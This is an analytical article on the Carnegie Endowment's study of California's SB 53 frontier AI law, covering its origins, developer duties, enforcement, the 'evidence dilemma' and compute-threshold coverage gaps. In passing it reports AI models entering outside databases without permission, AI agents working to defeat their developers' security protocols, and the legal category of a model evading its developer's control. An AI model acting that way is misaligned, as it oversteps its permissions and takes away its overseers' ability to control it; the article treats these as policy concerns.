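# The Carnegie Endowment's "Trust but Verify" study of California's frontier AI law

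## The study and the law it examines

*Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond* examines the choices California faces as it puts its law on advanced artificial intelligence into practice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published the study on 10 November 2026. The law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law aimed specifically at the companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

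SB 53 leaves most technical decisions to developers. It does not specify how a developer must test a model, or how dangerous a model must be before the developer withholds it. A large developer must publish a document explaining how it will decide these things, follow it, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. Under this "trust but verify" arrangement, developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies or outsiders check their claims. Much depends on details that the legislature left open, which the study examines.

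### Who wrote the study, and for whom

The lead writer is Scott Singer, a Carnegie fellow who works on AI governance. Twelve others made up the writing group. Five of them did the work at Carnegie, and most of the rest came from Oxford, Berkeley and research organisations that specialise in AI policy or evaluation, including GovAI, Transluce and the Ada Lovelace Institute. A separate advisory group had five members: Dean Ball, Jason Elliott, Mark Ghilarducci, Dawn Song and Philip Zelikow.

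According to notes to the author list, five of these people changed jobs after finishing their work on the study. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, is now at Anthropic, and Ball is at OpenAI. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The timing is some reassurance, but advice on how to handle incident reports still comes partly from someone who has joined the office that handles them, and two of the eighteen people named now work for frontier model developers, the industry the law regulates.

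A second tie is intellectual, since the idea of "trust but verify" for frontier AI comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (from here on, the 2025 California Report). Singer was one of its lead writers, as he disclosed in a commentary on the new law, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of the group that produced the report, and Ian Klaus, also in the study's writing group, was among the report's authors. Singer and colleagues say openly that they want to guide implementation and raise the odds that laws like SB 53 succeed. The study is therefore better read as a manual from the approach's advocates than as an outside appraisal, though they also write that SB 53 should not be the last word on how the United States governs advanced AI.

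The study has three parts, called Foregrounding, Foundations and Frontiers, and is meant for three kinds of reader. Part 1 is for anyone who wants the general idea. It explains the logic of the law, previews its requirements and draws broader lessons. Readers who want more detail can read the introductions to the chapters in Parts 2 and 3, each of which explains why one component of the approach matters, how it appears in SB 53 and what trade-offs it raises. The full chapters are a reference for officials and others who have to settle the hard implementation questions.

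### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative staff analysis, summarises the earlier bill's provisions. Developers of models that took more than $100 million and a very large amount of computing to train would have had to hire outside auditors and, before training began, put safety protocols in place, including the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and update the rules. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a model covered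 by the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it operated in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

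Newsom's complaint about size also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so it too concentrates on the biggest developers. The two bills differ most in how much they require of those developers. Legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

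On the day of the veto, the governor also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Cuéllar, who was then Carnegie's president. Their report, the 2025 California Report, was published on 17 June 2025. It offered principles on transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whom to regulate, without taking a side on any particular bill.

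Wiener's new bill drew on those principles, but legislators narrowed it before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their concessions to opponents, many of them made in amendments dated 5 September 2025, days before the final vote. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and a power for the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm, and they dropped whistleblower protection for contractors while keeping it for employees. They also replaced public risk assessments of models that companies use internally with confidential summaries. The loss of the audits was probably the most consequential change for a law that its supporters describe as "trust but verify", because an audit is the most direct form of verification.

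Anthropic supported the bill, along with a coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. It passed the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill sixteen days later, exactly a year after the veto. Cuéllar, Li and Chayes said in the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

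### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two tiers of duties. A "frontier developer" is, roughly, anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra obligations.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Where it goes |
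|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Company website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | At or before release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Company website |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |
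| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, exempt from public records requests |
| Anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported | Company officers and directors, each quarter |

The scheme centres on the safety framework, which must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which the developer would judge a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and its response to incidents. Another is the use of models within the company, including the risk that a model used only by staff gets round the controls on it. The act prescribes no particular test or safeguard for any of these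 subjects. In the committee's reading, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But once a large developer has published its framework, it must by law follow it.

A transparency report from a smaller frontier developer need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may include all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish alongside a new model. They may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow,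 and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law requires every frontier developer to report a short list of incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must notify whichever authority is appropriate to the incident, which could be the police, within 24 hours. Early commentary by Singer and Phillips-Robins incorrectly describes reporting as a duty of large developers, who must notify Cal OES immediately in such emergencies.

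The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The other provision protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence,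 a heavy burden, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The provision covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly all these duties refer back to one term, so its definition sets the range of the whole law. Under the California Legislature's text, a catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute in a material way to harm on a certain scale. The scale is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

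- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

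These conditions must all be met, so the definition is narrower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Ten thousand separate AI-run frauds that together cost $2 billion would not qualify unless they formed a single incident. For a biological weapon, it is enough that the model gave a human expert-level help, but for a cyberattack, the model must have acted without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack would therefore fall outside the second item on the list, however great the damage. The third item could cover it only if the model had also escaped someone's control.

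In an earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee, the threshold for deaths was more than 100, so the final law is broader than the draft on this point. The whistleblower chapter has its own version of the definition, which is wider in one respect because it refers to foundation models in general, while the main chapter refers only to those above the computing threshold. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a risk from a smaller model that the company's published framework need not cover.

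### Who enforces the law, and what a violation costs

Three state bodies share the work. Cal OES collects incident reports from developers and the public, as well as the confidential summaries about internal use. It must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Cal OES, best known for disaster response, has placed its information about SB 53 with its cybersecurity arm, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Its one notable rule-making power is to designate federal incident-reporting rules as an acceptable substitute for California's.

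The Attorney General receives whistleblowers' reports, publishes a yearly summary of them on similar terms, and is the only official who can sue for penalties. The Department of Technology has an advisory role. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". None of the three licenses models, and none has to approve a framework before the developer publishes it. (The act also provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the state finds the money.)

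The enacted law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on the violation's severity. Some accounts give the maximum as $10 million, which was the figure in an earlier draft. The Assembly committee's list of amendments records the reduction. A similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, may have added to the confusion. Its maximum for a first violation was $10 million when the state legislature passed it in June 2025, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which gives the correct figure for California.

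A large developer risks the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The sums are small for companies of this size, since one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a developer that only just counts as large. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or roughly $10 million for a model at that bill's $100 million threshold. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so a prosecutor might be able to multiply the figure, for instance by treating each defective report separately. Smaller frontier developers must also file transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for them if they do not.

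### What the law leaves to be decided

The study appeared about seven weeks before the first of the January 2027 deadlines. In their summary, Singer and colleagues identify three early design choices that they think will shape for years how California manages AI risk: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents.

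The act leaves each of these open in a different way. It sets specific numbers for coverage but requires the Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, and the legislature must vote on any change. It lists the ten subjects for frameworks but does not specify how much a developer must say about each, so the first published frameworks and the Attorney General's reaction to them may set the standard. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but it has no statutory scale for ranking them and can decide whether to pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

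## The argument for trusting developers and checking their claims

"Trust but Verify" defends SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious harm. They favor a first law designed mainly to produce evidence. They would trust frontier developers to design their own practices because those companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Legislators would then use what they learn from disclosure and checking to write better laws.

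Few people dispute that AI is advancing quickly. In June 2025, the 2025 California Report cited an international expert review which found that models could not carry out programming or research projects lasting several days. Seventeen months later, Singer and colleagues pointed to models that had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and had entered outside databases without permission.

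But speed is also a problem for their remedy, because SB 53 produces much of its evidence once a year. An incident in February 2026 would first appear, anonymised and aggregated, in the report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027. On the usual timetable that Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a bill passed later that year would take effect in January 2028, almost two years after the incident. This delay is the default, but it is avoidable, because Cal OES can send individual reports to the governor or legislature sooner and legislators can speed up a bill with a two-thirds vote.

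### The lesson of tobacco and oil

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from that international review, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts. The 2025 California Report adopted the phrase and concluded that California should use policy to generate evidence, through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. It used history to explain why the state should not rely only on companies' own claims.

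The study's first example is tobacco. By the 1950s independent researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, but in public they stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product", one executive explained. When the first regulation came in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single line of warning on each packet, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Only lawsuits made the internal research public. The 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

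The energy industry followed a similar course. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet on expanding fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

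The report concluded from this that governments should trust industry's expertise but have third parties verify its claims. It added that it was not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, many of which have themselves called for transparency.

The analogy is weaker in another respect. Tobacco and oil companies had good science and hid it. AI developers might do the same, but they might also not know how dangerous their models are. The 2025 California Report allows for this possibility, calling developers on their own "simply inadequate" to understand the technology fully, especially its risks. A whistleblower or a lawsuit can expose findings that a company has hidden, but if nobody has run the tests, someone outside the company has to run them.

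### How much of SB 53 is verification

SB 53 contains both halves of the approach, in very unequal amounts.

| Provision | Trust or verify | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Trust | The developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Transparency report | Trust | The developer summarises its own assessments and states how far outsiders took part |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Trust | The developer summarises its own assessments for Cal OES |
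| Incident reports | Mostly trust | The developer finds and reports the incident; Cal OES must review the report, and members of the public can file their own |
| Ban on false statements, and duty to follow the framework | Verify | The Attorney General can sue for penalties |
| Whistleblower protection | Verify | Certain safety staff can take evidence to the Attorney General |
| Five-year retention of redacted material | Verify | An investigator could later compare the full text with the published one |

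Nearly all the "verify" provisions depend on somebody bringing a problem to the state. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not require any agency to read the published frameworks or transparency reports, and it creates no right to inspect a developer's tests. Cal OES must review incident reports, but its only express duties for the summaries about internal use are to set up a way to receive them and to keep them secure. The Attorney General can punish a lie or a broken promise after learning of it, most likely from an employee. Late amendments narrowed the protections for employees who come forward, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

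Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion. The gaps it lists in the act include the lack of a mandatory independent audit and of a dedicated regulator.

Legislators took several of the act's findings almost verbatim from the 2025 California Report. The report named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The corresponding finding in AGORA's copy of the act has the same sentence but omits third-party evaluations, which are a way to check developers' claims.

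Singer and colleagues write that the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims about risks and about how well their practices work. That is a fair description of the approach, but it gives SB 53 too much credit. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent verification organizations, and another to regulate AI auditors, but Moses points out that neither requires developers to be audited.

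Politics explains the removal of the audit requirement better than the evidence dilemma does. The dilemma gives legislators a reason to hesitate before setting a safety standard, since they might choose the wrong one. But audits produce evidence, so a legislature that wanted more evidence would have had good reason to keep the requirement. The bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

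### When the discloser picks what to measure

The quality of developers' own documents matters a great deal if they will supply most of the evidence. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of the law, points out that companies must say what they are doing but need not prove that it works. The act's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its operative sections prescribe no common test, so a legislator comparing two developers' reports may be comparing results from different tests.

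*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) provides some direct evidence on how informative developers' own disclosures are. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. For 64 per cent of the material changes, someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 per cent if a vague mention counted as disclosure. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers' accounts were more likely to leave out or blur a weakening (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent).

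A language model did the first round of coding for these figures, Zhu then adjudicated part of it, and no second person coded the material independently. Counting changes also gives trivial and serious loosenings equal weight, and some of the weakened commitments may have been bad ones. The corpus includes revisions from before SB 53 took effect. But the difference between weakenings and strengthenings is hard to attribute to carelessness, which should affect both about equally.

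One of Zhu's examples is an Anthropic document, separate from the company's main safety policy, whose wording is close to that of the California statute. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts the document, so readers have no way to check what Anthropic says it changed.

Anthropic also provides the best evidence that disclosure can work. It has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its main policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, and the mark-up showed all five material changes. SB 53's requirement is less useful, because a developer must justify a material change but need not list what it changed. So part of the problem is the form of disclosure California chose, which the legislature could fix without settling any scientific question about AI risk.

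The premise about expertise has a related weakness because it conflates knowledge with access. Developers have unmatched access to their own unreleased models, training records and internal tests, but other people also have the expertise to interpret them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), an analysis of the public comments that federal agencies received on AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters. Citations are a crude measure of expertise and provide no information about an unreleased model. Still, the finding suggests that if a state gave outsiders access, some would be able to use it.

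The same analysis discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain influence over a regulator through the volume and complexity of their submissions. Cal OES could be vulnerable to this because it is an emergency agency that receives quarterly technical summaries from companies that know far more than it does.

The essay from Stanford Law School goes further and doubts disclosure as a method, arguing that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples prove less than they seem to, because nobody knows what would have happened without the disclosures. The essay also criticizes the theory that markets, shareholders and bad publicity discipline a company once the facts are out. Singer and colleagues rely mainly on a different mechanism, in which the government learns from disclosures what to require next.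 That could work even if no investor ever read a safety framework, but it fails if nobody in government has the job of learning from the disclosures. The lack of anyone with that job therefore matters more to their argument than the size of the fines.

### Acting early and acting late

The third historical case in the 2025 California Report weighs against a light first law, even though the fear of entrenching bad rules seems to favour one. The designers of the early internet wrote its protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It escaped his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government prosecuted the student but left the underlying design alone, and the weaknesses persisted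 as the network became commercial.

Here the lack of an early rule caused the entrenchment. In the tobacco case, the cause was weak federal regulation that overrode stronger state efforts. As Singer and colleagues stress, early choices tend to last, which is a reason to choose carefully but not in itself a reason to regulate lightly.

Waiting for evidence is even harder to defend if the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They also say that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used the language of evidence-based policy to delay regulation. They object to governments that demand evidence while doing little to produce it, but they do not reject the Carnegie approach.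 They think the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study AI risks, and they propose 15 regulatory goals to that end.

The 2025 California Report mostly avoids that mistake. It counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, as evidence. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. It also cites a British government review of climate economics, which estimated the cost of action at about 1 per cent of global GDP a year and the cost of inaction at 5 per cent or more.

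SB 53 only partly follows this broad view of evidence. The frameworks and risk assessments address possible future harms, but three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that somebody has already suffered harm.

Events in 2026 tested the wait-and-learn approach under fairly favorable conditions, because the warnings came before any catastrophe and the state responded to them. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that alarm over such incidents led Newsom to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including an emergency "kill switch".

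That is roughly the sequence supporters of an evidence-first law would want, but it depended on the early failures being survivable. It also left California short of people and institutions to check developers' claims. The criteria for designating independent verification organizations are not due until May 2027. Building that capacity takes years, and the state could have started without first deciding how dangerous AI is. This delay seems a stronger objection to SB 53 than that it should have banned more.

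### The case for a narrow first law

The best defence of the law's modest requirements is that nobody knew in 2025 what a good safety standard would be. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, notes that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour by models. A test written into statute would have been partly guesswork, and companies would have had to keep passing it even after it stopped measuring anything useful. Reporting leaves developers free to try different methods and lets legislators compare them.

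This argument is persuasive about technical standards, where it could reasonably lead a legislature to prefer SB 53 to SB 1047. It is much weaker against outside checking, because an auditor can test whether a company did what it promised without any agreement on what every company should promise.

The defenders also disagree about what counts as evidence. The Reason Foundation praises the law for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The 2025 California Report expressly includes predicted harms, and its argument depends on them. On the Reason Foundation's reading, a legislature would not act until the harms that make waiting dangerous had happened.

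History gives some support to starting with the narrow approach. The 2025 report's examples of successful regulation are pesticides, building codes and seat belts. All three ended in binding requirements, such as the maximum stair height in building codes. But building codes developed through trial and error, and the federal government mandated seat belts only in 1968, almost a decade after Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959. The report's writers think society has only a fraction of that time with AI.

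Even the Reason Foundation warns that reporting could become a formality. Large developers must file summaries of internal use on schedule even when nothing has changed, and unless Cal OES analyses them, useful information could get lost among routine filings. The foundation adds that such a failure might push legislators towards heavier regulation.

Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". They say California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and builds its own successors. The first two steps would fix weaknesses in the "verify" half of "trust but verify".

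California was already working on rules that went beyond its first law. Eight days after the study appeared, officials recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that by early December Newsom was planning an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, with preparations starting before the legislature had passed them.

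## Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains an AI model using enough computing power, but it applies in full only to companies that also have enough revenue. Both thresholds are fixed numbers, but whether a developer meets the computing threshold can depend on how it counts computing work that outsiders cannot see. Some ways of building a powerful model also stay below that threshold.

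### The definitions and the two tiers

The California Legislature defined a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to design proteins would not qualify, however much computing went into training it, even though biological weapons are among the main risks the act addresses.

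A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and who has used or intends to use the required amount of computing. Because intended computing counts, a company can become a frontier developer months before it has a model to release. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory inside a big corporation therefore counts as a large frontier developer even if its own sales are small.

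Every frontier developer must produce transparency reports and incident reports, while the requirements for a safety framework and risk summaries, and the civil penalties, apply only to large ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the $500 million revenue threshold as a condition of being covered, but the law also covers smaller frontier developers.

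Neither number comes from a finding about danger. The computing threshold dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. Supporters of SB 1047 used the same figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research had shown models above the threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the figure "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026, *Beyond FLOPs*).

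According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added the revenue test to avoid overburdening start-ups and first set it at $100 million. They later raised it to $500 million, which exempted a frontier developer with, say, $300 million in annual revenue from publishing a safety framework.

### Counting the operations

The act does not prescribe a method of measurement. A developer can log its own computing, but people who plan a training run or study one from outside usually rely on a rule of thumb:

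operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The formula multiplies by six because running each token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

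A model with 100 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens would need

6 × 10^11 × (6 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

or a little over a third of the threshold. But that covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The act also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. If the developer spends a further 7 × 10^25 operations on this, the total comes to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is over the line.

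The total exceeds the threshold by only 6 per cent, so the method of counting matters. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains once on everything the model produces, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning budget goes on producing attempts. Without that quarter, the total falls to 8.85 × 10^25, below the threshold. The wording of the act favours including it, since producing attempts is part of reinforcement learning, but does not settle the point.

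Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions. Should a developer count the computing that another model used to write the training data? If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? A model that keeps learning while customers use it might never have a final total. These uncertainties mattered less when pretraining took about 99 per cent of the computing. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages took 10 to 20 per cent, and they expected that share to grow. In the example above, later stages take about two-thirds.

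Outsiders know very little about how much computing power went into training each model. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the heavier duties would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, but that is probably too few. Anthropic has published a framework that closely follows the statute's wording, which suggests that it considers itself covered, and outside estimates depend on the information companies release. California is not much better able to tell how much computing a model used. The act does not require frontier developers to register or give any agency a specific right to see their computing records, so a company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold can file nothing.

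### Small models, borrowed models and labs without customers

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. When a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", the act adds the computing used to train that earlier model to the total. A distilled model is usually a new model with its own parameters, so the larger model's training probably does not count towards its total. When a developer prunes an existing model by deleting its less useful parameters, the original training run still counts. Maldonado groups the two techniques together as ways to get high capability without a large training run, but the act could cover a pruned model and not an equally capable distilled one.

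Small models can be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, although it was unlikely to have crossed the law's threshold. The law requires a large frontier developer to apply its framework only to its frontier models, and does not require a transparency report for smaller ones. New York's legislators included distilled models in their bill but later removed them.

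How much this matters depends on who does the distilling. A company that distills a model it has already assessed has a fair idea of the most the smaller model can do, but not of whether the safeguards survived. If a rival has copied the model's abilities by collecting its answers, there may be no such assessment, and the rival may have no obligations to the state.

The act may leave a gap when a company modifies someone else's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second uses another 6 × 10^25 to modify it. The result, at 1.3 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company used enough to qualify. Read literally, the act therefore imposes no duties on anyone for that model.

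A court might resist that conclusion, because the act calls for a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes. But if all of the first company's computing counted toward the second company's total, a start-up that spent a weekend adapting a published frontier model would become a frontier developer. The literal reading fits the text better and burdens start-ups less, but it leaves the gap open.

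The act's definitions do not mention nationality, so they can apply to foreign developers such as Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under the act, since others can then copy and modify the model. If Moonshot used more than 10^26 operations to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, it must publish a transparency report and notify California of any critical safety incident. It must also publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. But to enforce these duties, the Attorney General would have to convince a court that it had jurisdiction over Moonshot, and then collect any penalty from a company in China. An American business that only hosts the model for Californian customers has no duties under the act, because it did not train the model. Changing the compute threshold would not make enforcement easier or extend the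 act to hosts.

The act more easily covers a well-funded lab with little revenue, but it imposes few duties on one. Money from investors is not revenue, so a lab could raise $5 billion, train one of the largest models in the world and remain in the lower tier. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that such a company must publish basic information about its model even before it earns anything. But that duty begins only at deployment, and giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. If the lab keeps the model for its own staff, the model is still a frontier model, but the lab need not publish anything about it. Large developers, by contrast, must address internal use in their frameworks and in confidential summaries to the state.

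The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's sales, so a lab whose sales pass $500 million in March stays in the lower tier until the following January. That is a long delay when models improve every few months.

### Computing, revenue, capability or spending

Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among California's important early decisions, but their summary does not recommend a trigger for coverage. Others have proposed several triggers. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, suggested in its comments on the draft 2025 California Report that a good definition should track risk and be hard to circumvent, clear, and flexible. No single trigger does well on all four criteria.

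| Trigger | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | Distilled models, and ability that comes from computing at the time of use | Stop just below the line, distil a larger model, or shift computing from training to use |
| Revenue | Well-funded labs with few sales | Delay selling the model |
| Capability | Dangerous abilities that tests do not bring out | Test less, or test badly |
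| Spending on AI | Cheap models built on other companies' work | Reclassify costs, or split work between separate companies |

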